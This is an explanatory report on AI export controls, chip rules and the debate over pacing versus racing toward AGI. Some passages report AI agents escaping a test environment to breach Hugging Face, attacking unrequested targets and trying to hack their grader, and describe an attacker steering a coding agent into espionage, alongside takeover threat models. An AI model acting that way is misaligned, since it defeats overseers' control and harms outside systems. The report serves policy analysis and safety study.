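# How AI Security and Export-Control Policies Affect Alignment and Catastrophic Risk

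## The policies and the question

AI security and export-control policies are government rules on who may buy the hardware behind advanced AI, who may use the finished systems, and how carefully developers must guard them. The United States has built up such rules since 2022, mostly aimed at China, and China has begun to limit its own imports of American chips. These two countries dominate the subject because they hold most of the hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts their joint share of the computing power for the most capable AI at about ninety per cent.

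Officials defend the rules on grounds of national security and economic advantage. The rules also have side effects on the problem of keeping very capable AI systems doing what people want. The question is whether they make that problem easier or harder to solve, and so lower or raise the chance of a catastrophe.

### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. A case from July 2026 shows the difficulty on a small scale. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that the models followed OpenAI's instructions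 to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the staff had failed to enforce any boundary. On either account, the instructions did not fully express what the operators wanted.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large, hard-to-reverse harm. The main form here is loss of control over AI, where systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. Mass misuse, war and a seizure of power also count. Misuse has already happened on a small scale. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that a state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into running an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. A catastrophe would be something like the same method succeeding against a country's power grid and hospitals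 at once.

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons why governments try to control compute rather than data or algorithms. A large training run draws enough power for outsiders to detect it, a seller can withhold chips from a buyer, and a regulator can count the arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act uses such a count. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it puts extra duties on the developer. Companies and state projects that train the most capable models are called frontier developers.

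Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to any input. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download for free. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and scheduled the full set for public release the same month.

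Distillation transfers part of a model's ability without copying its weights. A company might send a million programming questions to a rival's chatbot, collect the answers and train its own model on them. Better security for the weights does little to prevent this, because the chatbot's answers are available to any customer.

A lead is how many months a follower is behind the most advanced developer. If the front-runner reaches a level in March and another company reaches it in September, the lead is six months. Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. With a six-month lead, catch-up time could be four months if the follower can copy published methods, or a year if the follower is short of chips. Catch-up time, rather than the lead, determines how long a leader can halt and work on safety before the follower reaches its level.

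Neither quantity is easy to infer from a test. When the British and American government AI institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Converting that gap into months requires an assumption about how quickly models improve from one score to the other.

### The kinds of policy

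An export control is a legal rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or services to certain countries or persons. For AI, the most important listed goods are advanced chips and the machines that make them, notably the lithography systems of the Dutch company ASML, which print the finest circuits. Controls on chips limit what a country can buy now, while controls on equipment limit what its own factories can produce later.

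A developer that cannot import chips can still rent them from a data centre in a third country and use them over the internet. Limits on remote use therefore make the data centre's supplier or operator responsible for who the customers are.

Governments can also require licences for models themselves. In January 2025 the United States wrote a licence requirement for the weights of certain closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to apply for licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person.

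Protecting model weights means tightening security inside the developer by giving fewer employees access, isolating machines, and setting alarms for large outgoing transfers. It belongs with chip controls because a thief who copies the weights gets the product of a huge training run without needing the chips to train the model, though the thief still needs some chips to run it.

Other policies are meant to speed up AI development. A government can supply money, land and electricity, or it can remove requirements on developers. Ansari describes an American example of the second approach. An October 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above a set amount of compute, and a new administration revoked it in January 2025. The revocation reduced developers' paperwork and the information the government received.

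Centralisation means reducing the number of projects that train frontier models, in the extreme case to one. Ansari's survey includes a proposal for a frontier AI partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies, which would bring at least part of that work into a joint project.

### The chip rules since 2022

The present system dates from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, added certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to its control list. It also required licences for items bound for supercomputers and chip production in China, and extended its controls to some products made outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) cited concerns about weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. A summary by the law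 firm Thompson Hine, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), describes the aim as restricting China's ability to buy and make high-end chips with military uses.

In October 2023 the Bureau tightened the rules. Both rounds require a licence for any chip above a certain level of performance, regardless of its name. Ansari quotes a description of the two rounds together as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime for AI chips, and points out that the controls depend on being able to check what happens to a chip after its sale but don't provide a way to do so.

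The outgoing Biden administration then tried to extend export controls to the whole world. On 13 January 2025 it announced a framework for the diffusion, or spread, of AI technology. The framework covered both chips and closed model weights, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), and would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives 15 May as the deadline for companies to comply. That May, after protests from industry and from allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Most of the text, including the category for model weights, stayed on the books unenforced until the Bureau formally removed it in November 2026, 22 months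 after the announcement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

The next change loosened the rules for China. On 8 December 2025, as JD Supra records, President Trump announced that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. Until then the Bureau had reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial; under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it decides case by case. The conditions are detailed:

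- The chip must score below 21,000 in total processing performance, a figure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and must stay under a ceiling on memory bandwidth.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China may not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own remote users.

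*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 to 3.54 times.

Actual sales to China started slowly and did not last. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached China. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation there, then stopped without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that the Chinese government was itself restricting imports to reduce dependence on American technology, and that some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong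 awaiting Chinese approval. So by late 2026, China's own restrictions accounted for at least part of the limit on H200 sales there.

An American rule on the remote use of advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around the existing limits on shipments. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, counted across linked sites. That is about 570 chips at the January rule's cap of 21,000 points each, a small cluster by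 the standards of frontier training. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, because the Bureau sees a risk that chips sent there will end up in China.

In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and the Chinese government condemned the step as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The others are the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, and the package also covers chipmaking equipment such as ASML's.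 A similar attempt failed in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing. This time all three bills are in the House's final text, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Chips above the January ceiling already face a presumption of denial, so the Blackwell ban would mainly make it harder for a president to reopen sales by changing a rule, as happened with the H200.

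### Five routes from policy to alignment

A rule about chips or licences reaches alignment only indirectly, by changing the conditions under which people do the technical work.

The most familiar way these policies affect risk is by changing how much time there is for safety work. Researchers need months to test a new model, find out why it misbehaves and fix the cause. A policy that slows the followers can give the leader time for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Policies that speed everyone up reduce that time, and so can policies that push developers into racing, which means going as fast as possible for fear that a rival will arrive first.

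Developers also decide how many of their chips and engineers to devote to safety. Safety experiments use the same chips, and often the same engineers, as capability work. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and sets aside 1,000 for safety research. If it loses a tenth of its chips and refuses to shrink its main training run, it can end up with none left for safety research. A company with spare chips and no close competitor could double the 1,000, though nothing requires it to.

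These policies also affect who can study the models. Outside researchers can examine the internals of an open-weight model, retrain it and publish what they find, but with a closed model they depend on the access its developer grants. Licences for models and strict protection of weights restrict access further, for independent critics as well as thieves.

The number of developers also matters. When many companies compete closely, one that slows down mostly just falls behind. A single project has no domestic competitor to race against, but it also has no second team to notice its mistakes, and it gives whoever runs it a great deal of power.

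Finally, a policy can change whether rivals are able to agree on limits. An agreement needs some willingness on both sides and a way to verify that each company or country is keeping to its terms. Export controls can affect willingness by giving one side something to offer in a negotiation, or by persuading the other that the aim is to hold it back permanently. They also affect the hardware that inspectors would rely on. Ansari finds that the tools most useful for checking a treaty, such as meters built into the chips, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. These tools are practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. If China responds to the controls by building its own supply, that period would end sooner.

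One policy can raise the risk through some of these routes and lower it through others. Under the November rule on remote use, for example, a Chinese developer that rents 2,000 H200s from a data centre in Malaysia could lose them because the operator cannot get a licence. The developer's next model would come out later, which would lengthen the American lead and give the leading American company more time to test its own systems. But the Chinese developer, now short of chips, would have a reason to cut safety experiments before it cut training, and its government would have one more grievance to bring to any talks on limits. Whether the rule lowers the risk overall depends on the size of each effect, and on whether the American company uses the extra months to work on safety or to extend its lead.

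## The case for keeping a lead

Many American officials and AI executives want the United States, or democracies as a group, to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about what the lead is for. President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, treat the lead itself as protection, so they see anything that slows American companies as making the country less safe. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that American companies should use some of the time their lead gives them to make their systems safe, but not so much that they fall behind China.

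### Speed as security

The replies to Amodei's essay make the case for speed. Trump said that the United States was leading China and should keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged that the government "could put guardrails" but blamed the alarm on people who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a commentary that also opposes the slowdown. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

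Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He objected partly to haste, urging resistance to an "emergency moratorium" from Congress (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he ruled out any moratorium, saying the country would lose its edge to China, and added that companies can regulate themselves and should slow down if they want to (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

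In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, quotes Amodei as agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world.

The case for keeping a lead assumes that the first country to build AI as capable as people will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes this idea but describes it as common among American policymakers and think tanks. China is close behind, and American safety rules don't bind Chinese companies, so each week that a rule delays an American developer shortens the American lead by a week.

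Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in August 2026 that a policy slowing American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership. A month matters if the lead is short. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the lead at six to nine months on average. By that estimate, a month is 11 to 17 per cent of the lead.

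This argument covers the danger that a rival wins but omits the danger that the winner loses control of the AI it has built. The omission is harmless only if loss of control is very unlikely or if going faster doesn't make it more likely. Trump's remark about things that won't happen amounts to assuming that it is unlikely. Johnson relies on companies to slow down when they need to, but the competition he describes would discourage them from doing so.

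The administration has combined speed with some controls. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, called for lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres, but also for stricter enforcement of the chip rules and research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Officials have also defended limits on American companies. Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, said that the brief curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in 2026 served to protect infrastructure, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

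### What safety rules would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used numbers to examine the claim that safety rules would make the United States lose. Before the H200 decision of December 2025, he estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated with a lead of one to two years.

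Alexander then estimated the cost of complying with the rules that legislators were discussing. The main bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, call for the largest developers to publish safety policies, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models could attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government if the models can. Two non-profit organisations, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests on public models, with budgets that Alexander guessed were $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training a next-generation model.

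People at AI companies told him that the larger burden came from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure of 1 per cent of training costs. He added another 1 per cent for the rules he expected campaigners to ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. The combined 2 per cent would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, and each doubling of compute contributes equally to that lead, the developer would lose three to six days.

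Alexander's calculation is enough to refute the claim that testing and disclosure laws would give China the lead. Even if he were wrong by a factor of ten, and legislators passed ten such rules, costs would double and the compute advantage would still be fivefold. But his calculation doesn't apply to a moratorium, or to the slowdown that Amodei wants, because both would deliberately use up months of the lead. It also assumes that compute is a good guide to the lead. Chhabra puts the lead at six to nine months, well short of Alexander's one to two years, and blames distillation. Without it, he said, the United States could have been 12 to 18 months ahead.

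Alexander thinks some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes developers report how they secure unreleased weights, and securing a data centre so that a hostile AI can't hack its way out also makes it harder for a spy to hack in. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. He expects China to compete hardest in putting AI to use, so he worries more about laws like Colorado's 2024 AI law, which requires yearly assessments from any school, hospital or business that uses AI to make decisions.

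### Selling chips to keep buyers dependent

Some opponents of safety rules also want to sell American AI chips to China. Alexander cites David Sacks, then the White House's "AI and crypto czar", who opposed safety regulation and worked to dismantle export controls. Nvidia also lobbied for sales. The main argument for selling is that it keeps China dependent on chips whose supply America controls, because a Chinese company that can buy American chips has less reason to help develop Chinese ones. Supporters add that a shortage forces Chinese engineers to get more out of each chip, and that an overwhelming American lead might frighten the Chinese government into making chip independence its first priority.

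Alexander rejects all of this. China's government can buy foreign chips while funding domestic ones, and he argues that decades of access to Western technology have never persuaded it to give up making its own. When he wrote, Chinese models were no more efficient with compute than American ones. And someone who wants a small lead to avoid frightening Beijing can't also complain that safety rules would shrink it.

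He also compares how much chip sales and safety rules would shorten the American lead, using projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026. With no smuggling and no sales of advanced chips to China, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at its usual rate would cut the ratio to ten, and sales would cut it to about two. If the ratio for new chips became the ratio for all chips, a fall from ten to two would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months by Alexander's conversion, compared with a few days for the safety rules. Concern about China is therefore a much stronger reason to oppose the sales than to oppose the rules.

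China's own restrictions on H200 imports also count against the dependence argument, because American sellers can't keep Chinese buyers dependent when China's government sees that dependence as the threat. The restrictions have so far also kept the sales from eroding the American advantage as far as the projection allowed.

### A lead as time for safety

The idea that a lead can make time for safety work is older than Amodei's essay. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to get alignment right, while a country with a rival two months behind could not. He still advised racing ahead. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) describes his call for a "sprint to superintelligence" before China gets there. Amodei, by contrast, advises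 using the lead for safety starting now.

Earlier in 2026 he had signed an open letter in which employees of frontier developers asked for tools to slow development deliberately. Anthropic's endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called for such tools so that society could prepare. The September essay goes further, saying that companies should use the tools.

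Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems have become good at building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If left unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason is the July break-in at Hugging Face. In Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. He says agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the grader evaluating its performance. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed this only after the break-in.

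Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He offers no calculation for the 6 to 12 months. The cause of the incident is also disputed. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the staff who failed to enforce a boundary. If they are right, better isolation would provide much of the benefit, and a company might be able to improve it without slowing its research much. But Amodei reports similar, milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, so one team's carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

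A slowdown is worthwhile only if researchers can use the time. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, however, go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

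Amodei also wants the time gained by a lead to be used for public deliberation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had already compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, he warns that these projects would run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. If the projects got through those risks safely, he argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

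If the follower doesn't slow down, the leader can gain only as much extra time for safety work as the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and halves its speed, while the follower continues at the leader's old pace. The follower catches up after 12 months. In that time the leader has made six months' worth of progress, so it has gained six extra months for safety work. If the follower depends on copying the leader, it will slow down too, and the leader gets more time.

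Amodei wants an extra year or two, but Chhabra estimates the lead at six to nine months. American companies probably can't get that much time out of the lead they have. They need a longer lead or a Chinese agreement to slow down, and Amodei proposes pursuing both.

### The three steps

Under pacing, as Amodei defines it, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. It doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

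Amodei begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer would give a team from an outside organisation such as METR ongoing, employee-level access. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. The later steps depend on this one, because without it a company could promise to slow down and carry on in private. Anthropic committed to it immediately, and The Patriot Post reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind followed.

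In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

The third step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei wants any such agreement to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating wouldn't be catastrophic, since a country that secretly broke a broad agreement could shift the balance of power.

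By the time he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry. The new essay, which also announced a delay in Anthropic's own training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, outlines a federal law with five elements:

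- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier

According to the passages that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, states could go further in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development, which he considers infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

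Some critics distrust the people making this argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The November proposal for a law partly addresses his concern about self-policing, since a legislature rather than Amodei would set the limits.

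Mowshowitz's objection to the "race to the top" is harder to answer. Amodei uses the term for his hope that a careful company at the front will prompt its competitors to adopt better practices, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade if even the best company's safety practice is badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully.

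### Why hold export controls while slowing down

In September Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against smuggling and remote use of data centres outside the country (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November he again called for both coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls", and backed the three chip-control bills that Congress has attached to the annual defence bill.

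The controls are meant to lengthen the lead, and so give American companies more time for safety work. Chips are the obvious target because, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate, frontier AI depends on energy, talent and compute, and China meaningfully lags only on compute. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 that follow the same logic. In one, the United States tightens controls on compute and disrupts distillation, and democracies gain a commanding lead. In the other, it leaves the controls as they are or loosens them, and China is competitive near the frontier. American companies would then have hardly any lead to use for safety work.

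Amodei also expects the extra time to let the United States negotiate from a position of strength. He has a political reason for wanting China behind as well, since he has warned for years that authoritarian governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The News International that this concern sets Amodei apart from chief executives such as Sam Altman and Zuckerberg, who see the race mainly as economic.

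In his Patriot Post commentary, Geoffrey Douglas doubts that the controls can preserve the American lead. Smugglers get chips into China anyway, Chinese companies can lease computing power abroad, and spies can steal the models. The November 2026 rule on remote use narrows the leasing loophole, but smuggling and theft remain. Douglas also objects that the United States would have to hold back before it could know whether China would do the same. Amodei's rule of slowing by no more than the size of the lead partly answers this objection, because it limits the loss if China doesn't reciprocate. But it works only if Americans can measure the lead accurately while they are using it up.

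The Chinese response shows a different weakness, which matters particularly for Amodei's plan because that plan relies on both a longer lead and an eventual agreement. The measures used to extend the lead could prevent the agreement. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead over it. According to Chan, the link between export controls and safety has made China reluctant to discuss either one separately.

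### What a lead consists of

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never explains what the lead is in, how large it must be, how long it must last or how it provides protection. One country could have the best model for hard mathematics while the other runs more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that the lead that matters is a specific difference in ability that changes what one side can do to the other, rather than a higher place on a leaderboard. China would have a serious advantage, for example, if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure with AI and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. AI-driven drones, which Amodei uses as an example, require minerals, factories, engineers and military units as well as AI.

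Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the same systems will obey the Chinese state. This objection is less persuasive, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both cases: Chinese projects might lose control of their systems, and if they didn't, they could use them for conquest. But the second case depends on a chain of steps from a better model to military domination, and drones are the only part of that chain the passage describes.

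Bauschard's questions apply differently to Trump's and Amodei's uses of a lead. For Trump, the lead itself protects the country, so it has to exist in working weapons, cyber defences and industry. Amodei wants a lead to give time for safety, so it only has to exist in frontier research, and its value depends on how long the follower takes to catch up.

Alexander thinks China plans to accept models one to two years behind the American ones and to win by putting them into robots, drones and missile targeting first. If so, speeding up American frontier development would protect the country less than Trump supposes, and slowing it somewhat would do less damage than Zuckerberg fears. The exception would be a model so capable that it outweighed every advantage in factories and drones. Losing control of AI would also do the most harm during a race to build such a model.

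## The case that racing policies raise the danger

Critics argue that a country which treats AI as a race makes catastrophe more likely, even if it wins. Some object mainly to the speed, others to the accompanying export controls. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the most detailed case. It accepts, for the sake of argument, much of what supporters of racing believe, and still concludes that racing is in no country's interest.

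Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. A country races if the main goal of its frontier AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids anything that slows its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. Amodei wants American developers to slow down but still wants to hold China back, so only part of the criticism of racing applies to his plan.

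### The decision matrix

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine two countries that each choose whether to race or hold back. They give each outcome a value and change the values three times as their argument proceeds. The table shows the values for one of the two countries. Only the order of the values is meant to matter, not their size.

| Outcome for one country | Supporters' view | Counting the risks of a race | Doubting a decisive advantage | Adding the gains from cooperation |
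|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the supporters' view, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing scores 4 and holding back scores 3. If the rival races, racing scores 2 and holding back scores 0. So both countries race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

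The value of a mutual race falls from 2 to 1 once the authors count its risks. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean something about as bad as the deaths of 100 million people:

- Misaligned AGI takes over.
- Someone uses obedient AGI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Many smaller disruptions add up to a collapse.
- People hand power to AI systems bit by bit, because competitors are doing the same.

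Solving alignment would remove only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AGI. The other dangers also require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build. A race weakens the technical work too. Testing a model for dangerous abilities achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping when the model fails. If new models arrive twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each one. The matrix rests on the assumption that a race displaces some safety effort, and formal models of competition are attempts to measure how much.

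This change doesn't yet alter the advice to race, because racing still scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). But the paper adds in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, and doesn't pursue the point, which could matter more than anything in the table. If a mutual race were worse than losing one, a country should hold back even against a rival that was certain to race, since joining in would only make the disaster more likely. A supporter of racing can answer that the rival alone creates most of the danger, so a second racer adds little. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how likely loss of control is and how much a second racer adds to that likelihood.

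### Why the winner may not win much

Supporters of racing expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country would probably need a large lead in AI over its rival to gain one. If AI improves in steps, a country at step 30 might overpower one at step 15 but not one at step 29.

Large leads in AI are hard to build because followers can distil the leader's models or steal the weights. The paper cites a five-level security scale on which only the top level keeps out the best-resourced state attackers, and it puts AI companies at level two or three. A country that thought it was about to lose the race could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

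If AI speeds up AI research, the leader might pull ahead faster than its followers could react. But moving that fast would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, and then no country would have the advantage.

For these reasons the paper lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 and says that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only just true, because in the third column racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A nervous government would therefore still race.

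The paper could have gone further, though. If the winner gains less than supporters think, the loser should lose less too, yet the paper leaves the value of being left behind at 0. If that value rose above 1, holding back would be at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did. The argument from theft, however, holds only while security is poor. If developers learned to protect their weights, a decisive lead would be easier to keep, and so more tempting to race for.

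In the last column, cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint to 5, so each country does best by holding back if the other holds back and by racing if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the result depends on what each side expects of the other. If the numbers are taken literally, a country should hold back when it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, each country would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but the threshold would be two in three. So a government can't use the matrix to work out how much trust is enough.

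Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to do so.

### Being overtaken, provoking war and losing control

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) extend the argument to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. They think that in a race, the United States would risk being overtaken, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI.

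One argument against racing is that at most one country can win, and it might be China. This argument is weak on its own, because China can also overtake a country that holds back. It counts against racing only if the race makes China try harder.

War could come about in several ways. Faster military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, and a nuclear power that was losing ground might let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. A government might strike first if it feared that a rival's AI was about to locate its nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures against detection. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear alone could make governments quick to fire.

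They are more doubtful that a country would deliberately start a war to stop a rival's AI programme. Most politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over data centres that seem harmless. That could change if one side saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict.

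Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that the great powers deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether this would help. It might gain time for safety work, but a government that misjudged what a rival's data centre was doing could fire missiles at it.

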